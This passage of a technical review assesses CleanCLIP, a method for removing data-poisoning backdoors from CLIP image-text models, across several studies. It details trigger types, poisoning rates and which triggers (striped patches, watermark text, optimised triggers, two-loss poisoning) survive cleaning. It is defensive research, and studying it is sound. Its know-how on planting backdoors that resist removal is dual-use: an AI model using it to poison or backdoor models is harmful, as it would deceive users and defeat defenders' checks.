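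| Poisoned pairs | Training pairs | Share poisoned | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.26% | 2.38% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% | 3.66% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.94% | 7.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.85% | 10.91% |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.73% | 24.66% |

More of the backdoor survives cleaning when the training data has a higher concentration of poisoned examples. Before cleaning, the attack success rate is almost equally high for all five models, so it doesn't indicate how hard a backdoor will be to remove.

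The results in the last two rows have another possible explanation. A model trained on 500,000 pairs has seen far fewer clean images, so its features are probably worse, which might make cleaning harder regardless of the share of poison. But the first three rows come from training sets of the same size and show the same trend. This trend helps defenders somewhat, because an attacker who plants only a few pairs to avoid notice gets a backdoor that is easier to remove.

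### The cleaning data

The next table shows the attack success rate (in %) after cleaning with different amounts of CC3M data, and with 100,000 pairs from two other collections, MSCOCO and SBU Captions. MSCOCO contains photographs of everyday scenes with captions written for the dataset, and SBU Captions contains photographs that people posted online with their own captions.

| Attack | CC3M, 10,000 | CC3M, 50,000 | CC3M, 100,000 | MSCOCO | SBU |
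|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 53.00 | 50.32 | 10.46 | 29.31 | 2.5 |
| Blended | 5.9 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 0 | 19.74 |
| WaNet | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 3.79 | 5.4 |
| Label-consistent | 27.52 | 20.28 | 11.08 | 5.96 | 0.04 |
| Average | 21.65 | 18.09 | 7.21 | 9.76 | 6.92 |
| Average clean accuracy | 18.5 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Removing the patch triggers takes a lot of clean data, while 10,000 pairs are nearly enough for Blended and plenty for WaNet. Bansal and colleagues remark that the patches, which a person spots at once, are the hardest to remove from the model. But a larger set means longer training. If they always made ten passes, the 10,000-pair run had about 1,560 updates and the 100,000-pair run about 15,600. Perhaps more passes over a small set would work as well as a larger set, but they didn't try it.

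Cleaning with MSCOCO or SBU reduced average attack success to about the same level as cleaning with CC3M, but clean accuracy fell by almost four percentage points, a fifth of its original value. The paper attributes this drop to the difference between the new images and those in CC3M. That may be part of the reason, but these runs also used a learning rate of 0.0005, fifty times the default and equal to the peak rate in pretraining. Updates of that size could damage a model on any data. The paper reports that these settings gave the best results, but a defender without the trigger couldn't have chosen them the same way.

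The assumption that the CC3M cleaning data is clean is now in doubt. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar birthday-cake images in the original dataset, all with the same caption, and suspected that they act as an unintended backdoor. To check, they searched for a pattern that makes a CC3M model classify other images as the cake, and found one that worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. A similar search on a public model trained on the larger CC12M dataset found a pattern that worked on 98.92%. Such a search can sometimes find these patterns in models without a backdoor, so the high rates alone don't prove that one exists.

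If the cakes are spread evenly through CC3M, a random cleaning set of 100,000 pairs contains about 30 of them. This doesn't affect the banana results, but the cleaning data could reinforce one backdoor while the fine-tuning removes another. Nobody would notice, because the experiments only measure attack success for "banana".

### How reliable the numbers are

Bansal and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so each figure seems to come from one poisoned model that they cleaned once. The fall in attack success from 99% to about 10% or less on several triggers is too large to be an accident of the random seed, but smaller differences may be. Attack success for Blended went from 5.9% to 1.74% and back up to 7.2% as the cleaning set grew. There is no good reason why more clean data should strengthen a backdoor, so a swing of five points may just be variation between runs. The pattern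 in the MSCOCO and SBU columns, where the BadNet backdoor remains after cleaning on one dataset and the Blended backdoor remains after cleaning on the other, could also be noise.

The paper also has a few small inconsistencies. The average attack success before cleaning is 95.53% in a table but 95.93% in the text, and the MSCOCO and SBU runs last ten passes in one place and five in another. These don't change any conclusion, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact decimals.

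The choice of models limits the results more. All of them have the same type of image encoder, and all but one classify less than a fifth of ImageNet correctly. Such weak models have learned fairly weak links between pictures and words, so fine-tuning may disturb a backdoor in them more easily than in a strong model. The one test on OpenAI's CLIP is consistent with this, since more of the attack survived. But that model was poisoned during fine-tuning, with a larger share of poisoned data, and either difference could also explain the result.

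Every attack also had the same target, "banana". Bananas are easy to recognise and appear in ordinary web captions, so a random cleaning set probably contains some real banana photographs with matching captions. Fine-tuning on these may help restore the link between the word and the fruit. A target that rarely appears in the cleaning data would get little of this help, but the experiments didn't include one.

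## Independent repetitions on other pretrained models

Bansal and colleagues cleaned only models pretrained with the cross-modal loss alone. Some newer training methods, such as SLIP, add a within-modality loss during pretraining because it makes the model more accurate. Verma and colleagues tested whether CleanCLIP still works on models trained that way. They posted an early version of their study, *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, online in November 2023 and published the final version in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal.

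### Pairs of poisoned models

The study compares models in pairs, and in each pair, both models learn from the same poisoned data. One uses the cross-modal loss alone (a single-loss model), and the other uses both the cross-modal and within-modality losses (a two-loss model). The first two pairs use the same kinds of encoder as the original experiments. One pair trained on CC3M and the other on CC6M, a set of 6 million image-text pairs from the larger Conceptual 12M collection.

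Verma and colleagues put the BadNet patch on 1,500 images in CC3M and 3,000 in CC6M, 0.05% of each dataset. They replaced each patched image's caption with one of CLIP's 80 standard templates, filled in with "banana". A photograph of a Chinook helicopter, for example, got the caption "a drawing of a banana". All four models then classified more than 99% of triggered images as "banana".

Two-loss models are usually more accurate than single-loss models, and a difference in accuracy could itself affect the cleaning. To avoid this, the researchers took the most accurate version of each single-loss model and chose the saved version of the two-loss model closest to it in accuracy. The two versions still differ in other ways. The two-loss version may come from an earlier stage of training, and it trained on batches of 128 pairs instead of 256, so it had twice as many updates per pass through the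 data.

They cleaned each model by fine-tuning it for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs, in batches of 128 and with equal weights for the two losses. The main text gives up to 8 learning rates for some experiments and 14 for others, but the appendix lists between 12 and 85 for the main cleaning runs, with some repeats. They measured clean accuracy and attack success after every pass and treated the model at that point as a candidate, so 13 learning rates give 260 candidates. They reported the most accurate candidate within their 5% limit on attack success.

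### Results for models trained from scratch

| Training data | Losses in pretraining | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Cross-modal | 16.00% | 16.49% | +0.49 |
| CC6M | Cross-modal | 23.76% | 24.04% | +0.28 |
| CC3M | Both | 17.04% | 14.16% | −2.88 |
| CC6M | Both | 23.86% | 13.05% | −10.81 |

The original result held up for the single-loss models, and cleaning worked better than in the original experiments. Bansal and colleagues reduced BadNet's attack success rate to 10.46% at the default settings, while in these models it fell below 5% with no loss of accuracy. The extra passes and the choice of learning rate probably account for the difference. The small gains in accuracy may not be real, since each figure is the best of a few hundred candidates, scored on the same ImageNet photographs used to choose it.

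The two-loss models lost accuracy on both datasets. On CC6M, the search covered 460 candidates across 23 learning rates, and the best candidate with a low enough attack success rate had lost almost half its accuracy.

Choosing candidates by attack success favours CleanCLIP, since a real defender doesn't have the trigger needed to measure it. That the recipe failed even with this advantage makes the result more convincing.

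Verma and colleagues also cleaned the models with each loss separately. With either loss alone, attack success fell only when accuracy also dropped sharply, however the model had been pretrained. Bansal and colleagues, using a single learning rate, had found that the cross-modal loss alone had almost no effect on the backdoor. The wider search suggests that this loss can weaken a backdoor if the updates are large enough, but that it also damages the model. For models pretrained with a single loss, cleaning with both losses could remove the backdoor and keep the accuracy.

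### Relative loss and percentage points

The study mostly reports relative loss, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy before cleaning. The CC6M two-loss model's accuracy fell 10.81 percentage points, from 23.86% to 13.05%, which is a relative loss of 45%.

| Model | Pretrained or poisoned with the cross-modal loss | With both losses |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CC3M | 3% gain | 17% loss |
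| ResNet-50, CC6M | 1% gain | 45% loss |
| ResNet-50, CC6M, label-consistent attack | 10% gain | 16% loss |
| OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned by fine-tuning | 17% loss | 33% loss |
| Vision transformer, CC6M | 30% loss | 41% loss |

In the table, the CC3M two-loss model and OpenAI's model each lose 17% of their accuracy. That is less than 3 points for the CC3M model (the paper rounds this relative loss up to about 20%), but about 10 points for OpenAI's model, because it started at 60.30%. Users will probably care more about the points than the relative loss, since the points give the number of extra mistakes per hundred images.

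The two-loss model did worse in all five pairs. Each figure comes from one poisoned model, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but five results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. The different batch sizes may have contributed.

The label-consistent result shows that the difference isn't specific to BadNet's mismatched captions. Before cleaning, both models in that pair had about 23% clean accuracy and 88% attack success. Cleaning raised one model's accuracy to roughly 25% and lowered the other's to roughly 19%.

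### OpenAI's model and vision transformers

For the fourth pair, Verma and colleagues started from OpenAI's public CLIP and planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on the poisoned CC6M data, once with the cross-modal loss and once with both losses. Attack success reached 99.20% and 90.24%, respectively. Cleaning could reduce it to 5% only by lowering accuracy from about 60% to about 50% for the first model and 40% for the second. They tried 69 learning rates for the first and 85 for the second (including repeats), so too little tuning is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

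Both models in this pair had the same OpenAI pretraining, which used only the cross-modal loss, but they differed in the loss used to plant the backdoor. This experiment suggests that how hard the backdoor is to remove depends on the loss used while the model learns the trigger, not on the pretraining objective that the paper's title refers to. An attacker who poisons a public model and uploads it again can choose that loss. Adding a within-modality loss would make the backdoor harder to remove, although it lowered attack success by about nine points in this case.

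The model poisoned with both losses also had the lower attack success rate before cleaning. As in the experiments with different amounts of poison, the initial rate was a poor predictor of how hard the backdoor was to remove.

The fifth pair replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, an image encoder that processes small squares of a picture much as a language model processes words. Even the single-loss transformer lost 30% of its accuracy. Cleaning without reducing accuracy therefore worked only for the single-loss ResNet-50 models trained from scratch, and failed for the transformer and OpenAI's much stronger model regardless of the training loss.

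### Does cleaning fail because the losses match?

CleanCLIP fine-tunes with the same two losses used to pretrain a two-loss model, and that might be the whole problem. After dozens of passes with the within-modality loss, the model may have little left to learn from it, so fine-tuning would hardly change the features behind the backdoor. If so, adding a new loss should help.

Verma and colleagues tested this on the CC6M two-loss model with a technique called deep clustering. It gives each cleaning image one of 1,000 provisional labels and trains a linear classifier on top of the image encoder to predict them. The total loss becomes

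$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{within}} + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}$$

where the last term is the classifier's error and λ3 is its weight. The error also changes the encoder, because the classifier's input comes from there.

In one version, the labels came from sorting the encoder's own image vectors into 1,000 groups. In the other, SigLIP, a much stronger model with 83.08% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, assigned each image to an ImageNet class. The researchers call this version cheating, since a defender with a clean model that good would hardly need to repair a weak one. They included it to find the best that deep clustering could achieve.

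Neither version removed the backdoor while keeping accuracy. This is fairly good evidence against the simple explanation, but it isn't conclusive because two of the three terms were unchanged. The appendix lists values of λ3 up to 50, and at that weight the new term should have strongly influenced the updates.

The authors conclude that pretraining with both losses plants a stronger backdoor. This describes the result but doesn't explain it, because none of their measurements before cleaning showed a stronger backdoor.

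### Other attempts to clean the two-loss model

They also applied two techniques from other work to the CC6M two-loss model. One was heavy regularisation, which adds a penalty on the weights during fine-tuning. The other was shrink and perturb, which, before fine-tuning, multiplies all the weights by a number below 1 and adds random noise. Neither produced an acceptable model. Raising λ2 to 2, 4, 6 or 8 didn't either, and the results showed no clear trend.

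Longer training cut the accuracy loss almost in half. With up to 100 passes instead of 20, the best model with low attack success lost about 24% of its accuracy instead of 45%, leaving it at roughly 18% accuracy. The paper counts this as another failure, and the loss is still large, but the 45% figure is partly a result of stopping at 20 passes.

The experiment with more cleaning data is harder to interpret. With 200,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the relative loss rose to about 90%. More clean data shouldn't make cleaning that much worse, so the likely reason is the choice of learning rates. The search with 100,000 pairs tried ten values between 0.00003 and 0.001, while the search with 200,000 pairs tried only one. If the best learning rates lie in that range, the second search would have missed most of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that extra data is useless.

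### When to stop fine-tuning

Verma and colleagues tracked accuracy and attack success from pass to pass for the two CC6M models. For the single-loss model, three runs with different learning rates all moved smoothly towards high accuracy and low attack success and then stayed there. A defender could fine-tune for as long as their resources allow and keep the last version.

With the two-loss model, by contrast, the best version appeared partway through all three runs, and further passes could lower accuracy and raise attack success again. A defender can monitor accuracy but can't tell when the backdoor is returning. The recipe's fixed number of passes doesn't solve this, because the best stopping point varies from run to run.

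A defender who keeps the last version of the single-loss model should get accuracy close to the published result. For the two-loss model, the 13.05% comes from using the trigger to choose the best pass, so a real defender would probably do worse. Longer training reduced the damage to this model in the best case, but a defender has no reliable way to find the pass where that happens.

### Poisoned pairs in the cleaning data

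To test the effect of imperfectly clean data, Verma and colleagues put 5 or 10 poisoned pairs among the 100,000 cleaning pairs. Five pairs are 0.005% of the data, a tenth of the poisoned share in pretraining, so a defender who drew 100,000 pairs at random from the pretraining data would get about 50 poisoned pairs.

Five pairs were enough to make the cleaning ineffective. The single-loss models kept their accuracy, but their attack success rate stayed at around 30 to 50%. The two-loss model trained on CC6M reached 5% attack success only by losing about 80% of its accuracy. For the two-loss model trained on CC3M, no candidate got below 90% attack success.

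That last figure may overstate the effect of the five pairs. The CC3M search with contaminated data stopped at a learning rate of 0.00003, while the search with clean data went up to 0.004, so some of the failure could come from updates that were too small. However, the single-loss model trained on CC3M did much better with the same limited search.

The model trains on each poisoned pair once in each of the 20 passes, and each time the cross-modal loss reinforces the backdoor. In this experiment, the poison in the cleaning data matched the backdoor already in the model. Cleaning data from an unrelated source would be less likely to contain the same trigger, although Bansal and colleagues saw accuracy drop when they cleaned with MSCOCO or SBU Captions.

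Verma and colleagues advise people who train on web data to use the cross-modal loss alone and accept slightly lower accuracy, so that they can clean the model later. This only helps people who control the pretraining, since anyone who downloads a finished model has to accept the loss it was trained with. People who control the pretraining could also filter the data before training, which worked well in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

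### Default settings on OpenAI's vision transformers

In October 2025, Abdelraheem and colleagues ran CleanCLIP with the original default settings as a baseline for their own method. This re-run is useful because it used one fixed recipe, as a defender would, instead of choosing the best of several hundred candidates.

The models were two of OpenAI's public CLIP models with vision transformers, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. The researchers planted each backdoor by fine-tuning, with the same amounts of clean and poisoned data that Bansal and colleagues had used on OpenAI's ResNet-50. These are the results for three of the original attacks (all in %):

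| Model | Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNet | 61.69 | 51.41 | 84.48 | 4.11 |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 61.39 | 51.02 | 99.67 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 61.32 | 51.09 | 93.12 | 0.04 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNet | 74.89 | 68.99 | 99.93 | 1.38 |
| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 74.76 | 69.29 | 99.94 | 0.27 |
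| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 74.76 | 70.63 | 99.80 | 0.07 |

Attack success fell below 5% in all six cases, without any tuning. The triggers were noise and a warp, but *Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that existing cleaning methods fail against simple structured triggers. Still, CleanCLIP removed the backdoors from the standard attacks more completely than in the original experiment on OpenAI's ResNet-50, where 17.2% attack success remained.

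The smaller model lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy under each attack, a relative drop of 17%. Verma and colleagues found the same relative drop for the OpenAI model they had poisoned with the cross-modal loss. The larger model lost between 4 and 6 points, or 6 to 8% of its accuracy. Both did better than the vision transformer that Verma and colleagues trained from scratch, which lost 30%, so the type of encoder alone can't explain that drop. Six million pairs may be too few for a transformer to learn features that survive the cleaning.

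The learning rate may explain both the thorough removal and the damage. Abdelraheem and colleagues planted the backdoors with a peak learning rate of 0.000001 and cleaned the models with one ten times as high. Updates at the higher rate could easily undo what the poisoning had changed, along with some of what the model had learned in OpenAI's pretraining. A backdoor learned during the original pretraining, at a much higher learning rate, might be harder to remove. The three groups' experiments on OpenAI's model can't test this, because all of them planted the backdoor by fine-tuning.

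Cleaning also made the smaller model less accurate on other kinds of pictures. On SUN397, a set of photographs of places, its accuracy fell by 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it fell by 9 to 15 points, with the largest drop, from 63.84% to 48.38%, after cleaning BadNet. Cleaning lowered accuracy on ordinary images far more than planting the backdoor had, which lowered it by less than 3 points on either dataset.

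## Tests with structured and optimised triggers

Bansal and colleagues tested four attacks, which use only three kinds of trigger. A real attacker can choose another kind and may well have read the CleanCLIP paper, so good results on those three help the defender only if other triggers behave similarly.

Singh, Croce and Hein tested this in *Perturb and Recover*, posted in December 2024 and published in longer form in the Findings of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. They replaced the random pixels of BadNet and Blended with regular patterns and left the rest of each attack unchanged.

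### The structured triggers

They used four patterns:

- The striped patch has the same size as the BadNet patch, but consists of stripes one pixel wide in strong colours.
- Blended stripes cover the whole image with similar stripes, mixed in at a weight of 3%.
- Blended triangles cover the image with small, low-contrast triangles at a weight of 15%.
- The text trigger is the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red letters.

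The blended stripes are much fainter than the usual blended noise, which has a weight of 20%. People would notice the text at once but would have little reason to suspect it, because many pictures on the web carry a watermark.

The researchers started from OpenAI's public CLIP models. They planted each backdoor by fine-tuning on about 400,000 CC3M pairs, 2,000 of which (0.5%) carried the trigger and a caption about bananas. Bansal and colleagues had poisoned 0.3% of the pairs they used on OpenAI's model. The researchers then ran CleanCLIP on 250,000 other CC3M pairs.

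The researchers tried five combinations of cleaning settings on a ResNet-50 poisoned with the striped patch. They chose five passes in batches of 256, with a learning rate twice the CleanCLIP default, and kept these settings for every trigger on the two smaller encoders. Because they considered attack success when choosing, any advantage the settings give CleanCLIP should appear on the striped patch.

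### Attack success by trigger and encoder

The table gives attack success on ImageNet before and after cleaning, in %. A dash means that the researchers did not test the combination.

| Trigger | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | ViT-B/32 before | ViT-B/32 after | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 89.9 | 6.4 | – | – |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
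| Blended noise | 99.4 | 19.5 | 50.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Blended stripes | 95.6 | 61.8 | 99.8 | 15.2 | – | – |
| Blended triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 99.7 | 91.4 | – | – |
| Text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 99.8 | 62.9 | 99.3 | 83.4 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – | – |

The noise results on the ResNet-50 are close to the 17.2% that Bansal and colleagues measured for the noise patch on the same OpenAI model. The high numbers in the other rows are therefore unlikely to come from a badly run baseline, which would otherwise be a concern because the paper proposes a rival method, PAR.

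On both smaller encoders, every structured trigger survived cleaning better than either noise trigger, often by a wide margin. Replacing the noise in the patch with stripes raised attack success after cleaning from 14.5% to 62.3% on the ResNet-50, and from 6.4% to 86.8% on the ViT-B/32.

Clean accuracy fell by 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points in every run in the table, whether or not fine-tuning removed the backdoor. A defender who can only measure clean accuracy would see almost the same result for the triangles on the ViT-B/32 as for the noise patch, even though the remaining attack success was 91.4% for the triangles and 6.4% for the noise patch.

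The 0.1% for blended noise on the ViT-B/32 looks less impressive given that the attack had reached only 50.9% before CleanCLIP. But CleanCLIP also removed the much stronger version of this backdoor that Abdelraheem and colleagues had planted in the same type of model, so blended noise seems easy to remove from this encoder.

### Changes with the encoder

Which structured triggers are hardest to remove depends on the encoder. Blended stripes were almost the hardest trigger to remove from the ResNet-50 but the easiest of the four structured ones to remove from the ViT-B/32. Triangles were harder to remove from the ViT-B/32 (91.4%) than from the ResNet-50 (48.7%). A defender therefore can't assume that the triggers that are hard to remove from one model will also be hard to remove from another.

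The experiment gives little evidence on whether larger models are harder to clean. With the text trigger, 83.4% attack success remained on the ViT-L/14, against 62.9% on the ViT-B/32, but the larger model also had twice the share of poisoned data, a longer poisoning run and larger images. The striped patch covered 0.9% of the image for the ViT-L/14 and 0.5% for the ViT-B/32, and attack success with this trigger ended up about equal on the two models.

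Singh, Croce and Hein didn't test a noise trigger on the ViT-L/14, but Abdelraheem and colleagues did, and cleaning reduced the noise patch's attack success to 1.38%. But they poisoned the model at a low learning rate, which probably made cleaning easier, so the stripes may explain only part of the gap between 1.38% and 84.5%.

The 2026 version of the paper adds SigLIP, a model with the same two-encoder design as CLIP but a different training loss. After cleaning, the striped patch still worked on 56.8% of images and the text trigger on 87.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 6.3 points in the text run, more than in any of the CLIP runs.

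### The share of poison and the choice of target

Part of the difficulty comes from the amount of poison. When the researchers halved the share of poisoned data to 0.25%, the attack success remaining for the striped patch on the ResNet-50 fell from 62.3% to about 40%. This agrees with the trend that Bansal and colleagues found for the noise patch. But 40% is still more than twice the attack success that remained in their test on OpenAI's model, which used a slightly larger share of poison, so the stripes also add to the difficulty.

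The target label matters as well. Nearly all the other experiments on CleanCLIP use "banana", and these are among the few that don't. All three models here are ResNet-50s with the striped patch:

| Target label | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 53.4% | 99.2% | 37.7% |
| Banana | 53.0% | 99.8% | 62.3% |
| Strawberry | 53.6% | 99.2% | 72.9% |

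The targets may differ in how often they appear in the cleaning data, but the paper gives no counts, and three labels are too few to test whether frequency matters. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with a noise trigger, so it is unclear whether the 14.5% for the noise patch varies as much between targets. This matters because most of the favourable evidence for CleanCLIP comes from tests with banana as the target label.

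Some of the variation may also be due to chance. The CleanCLIP figures have no error bars, but three runs of PAR on the striped patch had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. If CleanCLIP varies by a similar amount, the difference between "banana" and "strawberry" could be mostly noise, while the difference between "refrigerator" and "strawberry" probably isn't.

### Adding stripes to the altered images

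*Perturb and Recover* attributes the results to the overlap between the trigger and the altered copies that CleanCLIP makes. If the altered copy of a clean image contains something like the trigger, the within-modality loss pulls the vectors of the image and its copy together, which trains the encoder to ignore the pattern. AutoAugment draws no stripes or letters, so the encoder is not trained to ignore the structured triggers.

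The researchers checked this by adding stripes to the set of alterations. On the ResNet-50 poisoned with blended stripes, the change lowered the attack success rate after cleaning from 61.8% to 0.1%, with no loss of clean accuracy compared with ordinary CleanCLIP. On the model with the text trigger, it lowered the rate only from 42.4% to 34.6%.

CleanCLIP can remove a structured trigger very well if the defender knows roughly what it looks like. This is of limited use, because the method is meant for defenders who don't know, and preparing for stripes hardly helped against text. A defender could prepare for many patterns at once, but an attacker could still choose one that wasn't included.

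The overlap explanation fits the rest of the data less well. The paper suggests that noise triggers are easy to remove because AutoAugment probably includes random noise, but AutoAugment has no such operation. The altered images were also of the same kind for both smaller encoders. If overlap alone decided the outcome, blended stripes should have been about equally hard to remove from each, but 61.8% attack success remained on one and 15.2% on the other. The experiment with added stripes shows that overlap is enough to remove a backdoor, but not that it is why CleanCLIP removes noise triggers.

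### Traces below the top answer

Attack success on ImageNet counts only the class that the model ranks first out of 1,000. A backdoor that no longer puts the target first can still push it near the top, which matters to someone who uses CLIP for search and looks at several results.

Singh, Croce and Hein tested the attacks on 5,000 images from MSCOCO. They counted an attack as successful if the target appeared among the model's five highest-ranked captions for an image with the trigger. After cleaning, attacks on the ResNet-50 succeeded for 19.4% of images with the noise patch, 44.3% with blended noise and 76.0% with blended stripes. On the ViT-B/32, the attack with triangles succeeded for 98.5% of images, almost as many as before cleaning.

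The paper also reports how often the model ranked a correct caption first. In the noise-patch experiment, the cleaned ResNet-50 did so for 44.3% of ordinary images and for 32.5% of the same images with the patch. The patch covers only half a percent of the picture, so most of that drop is probably left over from the backdoor. In the WaNet experiment, the figure fell from 43.2% to 23.1% when the images were warped, even though attack success on ImageNet was zero. Warping may make images harder to recognise for any model, and the paper has no unpoisoned model for comparison. Still, when a cleaned model no longer predicts "banana" for images with a trigger, it may still get them wrong.

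### Results from two other groups

Two other papers tested CleanCLIP on OpenAI's ResNet-50 with a wider range of triggers. *BadCLIP* (Liang, 2024) is mainly about a new attack, and *TA-Cleaner* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about a new defence, later renamed CleanerCLIP. Both papers poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 CC3M pairs. The table gives attack success in %.

| Trigger | Liang, before | Liang, after | Xun and colleagues, before | Xun and colleagues, after |
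|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 96.34 | 17.13 | 91.28 | 1.88 |
| Blended noise | 97.69 | 18.43 | 68.7 | 13.29 |
| WaNet | – | – | 91.83 | 0.53 |
| Sine wave (SIG) | 80.38 | 21.72 | 80.08 | 10.06 |
| Different for each image (SSBA) | 50.28 | 4.13 | 50.08 | 3.87 |
| TrojanVQA | 98.21 | 44.30 | – | – |

The sine wave is also a structured trigger, a regular pattern of soft bands over the whole image. CleanCLIP removed most of its backdoor, about as well as it did with blended noise. This complicates the account in *Perturb and Recover*, since a regular pattern evidently isn't enough to make a trigger hard to remove. The sine wave attack was weaker before cleaning, which may have made it easier to remove. The TrojanVQA trigger, which comes from an attack on systems that answer questions about pictures, was much harder to remove.

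Xun and colleagues also checked how often the target class, "banana", was among the model's ten highest-ranked classes after cleaning. With the noise patch, it ranked first for only 1.88% of images but was in the top ten for 17.11%. It was in the top ten for 47.97% of images with blended noise and 44.89% with the sine wave. If its rank were random, it would be in the top ten about 1% of the time. Even the noise triggers therefore still clearly affect a model that looks nearly clean on the usual measure, which counts only the top-ranked class.

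Liang also ran CleanCLIP on an unpoisoned copy of OpenAI's model, and the model's clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 55.44%. A defender who runs CleanCLIP as a precaution should expect to lose about four points of clean accuracy even if the model has no backdoor.

### Triggers optimised against the model

An attacker with access to the model can optimise a trigger against it, and backdoors with such triggers also resist CleanCLIP. How strongly they resist is in dispute. These three results are for the same type of attack on OpenAI's ResNet-50:

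| Cleaned by | Cleaning pairs | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | 100,000 | 53.98% | 98.81% | 89.60% |
| Xun and colleagues | 500,000 | 52.61% | 99.27% | 69.87% |
| *Perturb and Recover* | 250,000 | 53.8% | 98.8% | 40.1% |

It is not entirely clear what the 89.60% measures. Xun and colleagues cite it as a top-10 figure, meaning that "banana" was among the ten highest-ranked classes. Siyuan Liang is an author of both papers, which is some reason to trust this reading. If it were right, most of the disagreement between the first two rows would disappear, because Xun and colleagues' own top-10 figure after CleanCLIP is 91.96%.

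The other numbers show, however, that the 89.60% is an ordinary attack success rate, based on the model's first choice and comparable with the 40.1%. It is reported with a clean accuracy of 53.98%. When Xun and colleagues ran CleanCLIP on this attack, clean accuracy was 52.61% for the first choice and 88.99% for the top ten, so a figure of 54% can only refer to the first choice. Liang's attack success rate for the image-specific trigger before any cleaning, 50.28%, is also close to the first-choice figure from Xun and colleagues (50.08%) and far from their top-ten figure (92.16%).

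The last row comes from the poisoned model that Liang released, so the first and last rows describe the same backdoor. *Perturb and Recover* attributes the difference to better cleaning settings, which removed far more of the backdoor and left clean accuracy almost the same. This is plausible, and the researchers chose those settings on the striped patch, so they did not reach 40.1% by tuning against this trigger. But they also cleaned with two and a half times as many pairs, and nobody has separated the two effects. More data can't fully explain the difference, since Xun and colleagues used the most pairs and their result fell in the middle, with a lower learning rate and a backdoor they had planted themselves.

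Oddly, the noise patch shows little of this. The remaining attack success was 17.13% for Liang and 14.5% in *Perturb and Recover*, even though the second study used more poisoned data. Liang's version of CleanCLIP therefore worked about as well as anyone's on an easy trigger but failed on a hard one. A researcher who checks a set-up by reproducing the published noise-patch result could easily miss that its settings are poor for other triggers.

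The dispute matters less to a user of CleanCLIP than the gap suggests, because even an attack success rate of 40.1% is eight times the 5% limit that Verma and colleagues set for a cleaned model. The lowest rate for an optimised trigger after cleaning is 19.6%, on the ViT-B/32, down from 95.0%. Liang also tried cleaning with 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions, but attack success was still 87.21% and clean accuracy fell below 50%.

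The optimised trigger also works on classifiers that people build on top of CLIP. Liang ran the same kind of linear-classifier test as Bansal and colleagues, but on OpenAI's model. The trigger worked on 99.14% of images with the poisoned encoder and still worked on 66.40% after CleanCLIP. The noise patch worked on only 0.18% even without cleaning, so the linear classifier seems to be safe from it when the attacker adds it to OpenAI's model by a short fine-tuning run. The patch had done far better in the original test, where a small model learned the backdoor throughout its pretraining.

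## Experiments on why the recipe works

Bansal and colleagues tested the within-modality loss directly by fine-tuning their four CC3M models without it and checking whether the backdoor survived. They also tried the within-modality loss on its own.

### Each loss on its own

The table gives clean accuracy and attack success after cleaning, in %:

| Attack | Cross-modal only: accuracy | Attack success | Within-modality only: accuracy | Attack success | Both: accuracy | Attack success |
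|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 18.49 | 99.8 | 13.05 | 0.9 | 18.10 | 10.46 |
| Blended | 17.83 | 99.0 | 11.09 | 0.5 | 18.14 | 9.8 |
| WaNet | 17.87 | 98.0 | 12.79 | 0.02 | 18.69 | 0.1 |
| Label-consistent | 18.43 | 70.12 | 13.43 | 0.9 | 18.99 | 11.08 |

In these models, nearly all the cleaning depends on the within-modality loss. Fine-tuning with the cross-modal loss alone preserved the model's accuracy but left the BadNet backdoor almost intact. With the within-modality loss alone, all four backdoors were removed, but each model lost 30 to 40% of its accuracy. Using both losses removed most of the backdoor and kept accuracy near its original level.

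(For Blended, the paper gives 9.8% here and 7.2% in its comparison of cleaning-set sizes, although the settings look the same. The difference is another hint of how much single runs can vary.)

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the cross-modal loss preserves the match between images and captions while the within-modality loss breaks the backdoor. The results in the middle columns could also have a less favorable explanation. Without the cross-modal loss, the two encoders can drift apart. Because the backdoor is itself a match between image vectors and a caption vector, this drift would weaken it along with all the other matches. Bansal and colleagues accept that this happened to some extent.

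However, drift can't fully explain the backdoor's removal. With the within-modality loss alone, the BadNet model kept about two thirds of its accuracy but lost nearly all of its backdoor. Most of the backdoor was still removed when adding the cross-modal loss kept the encoders aligned.

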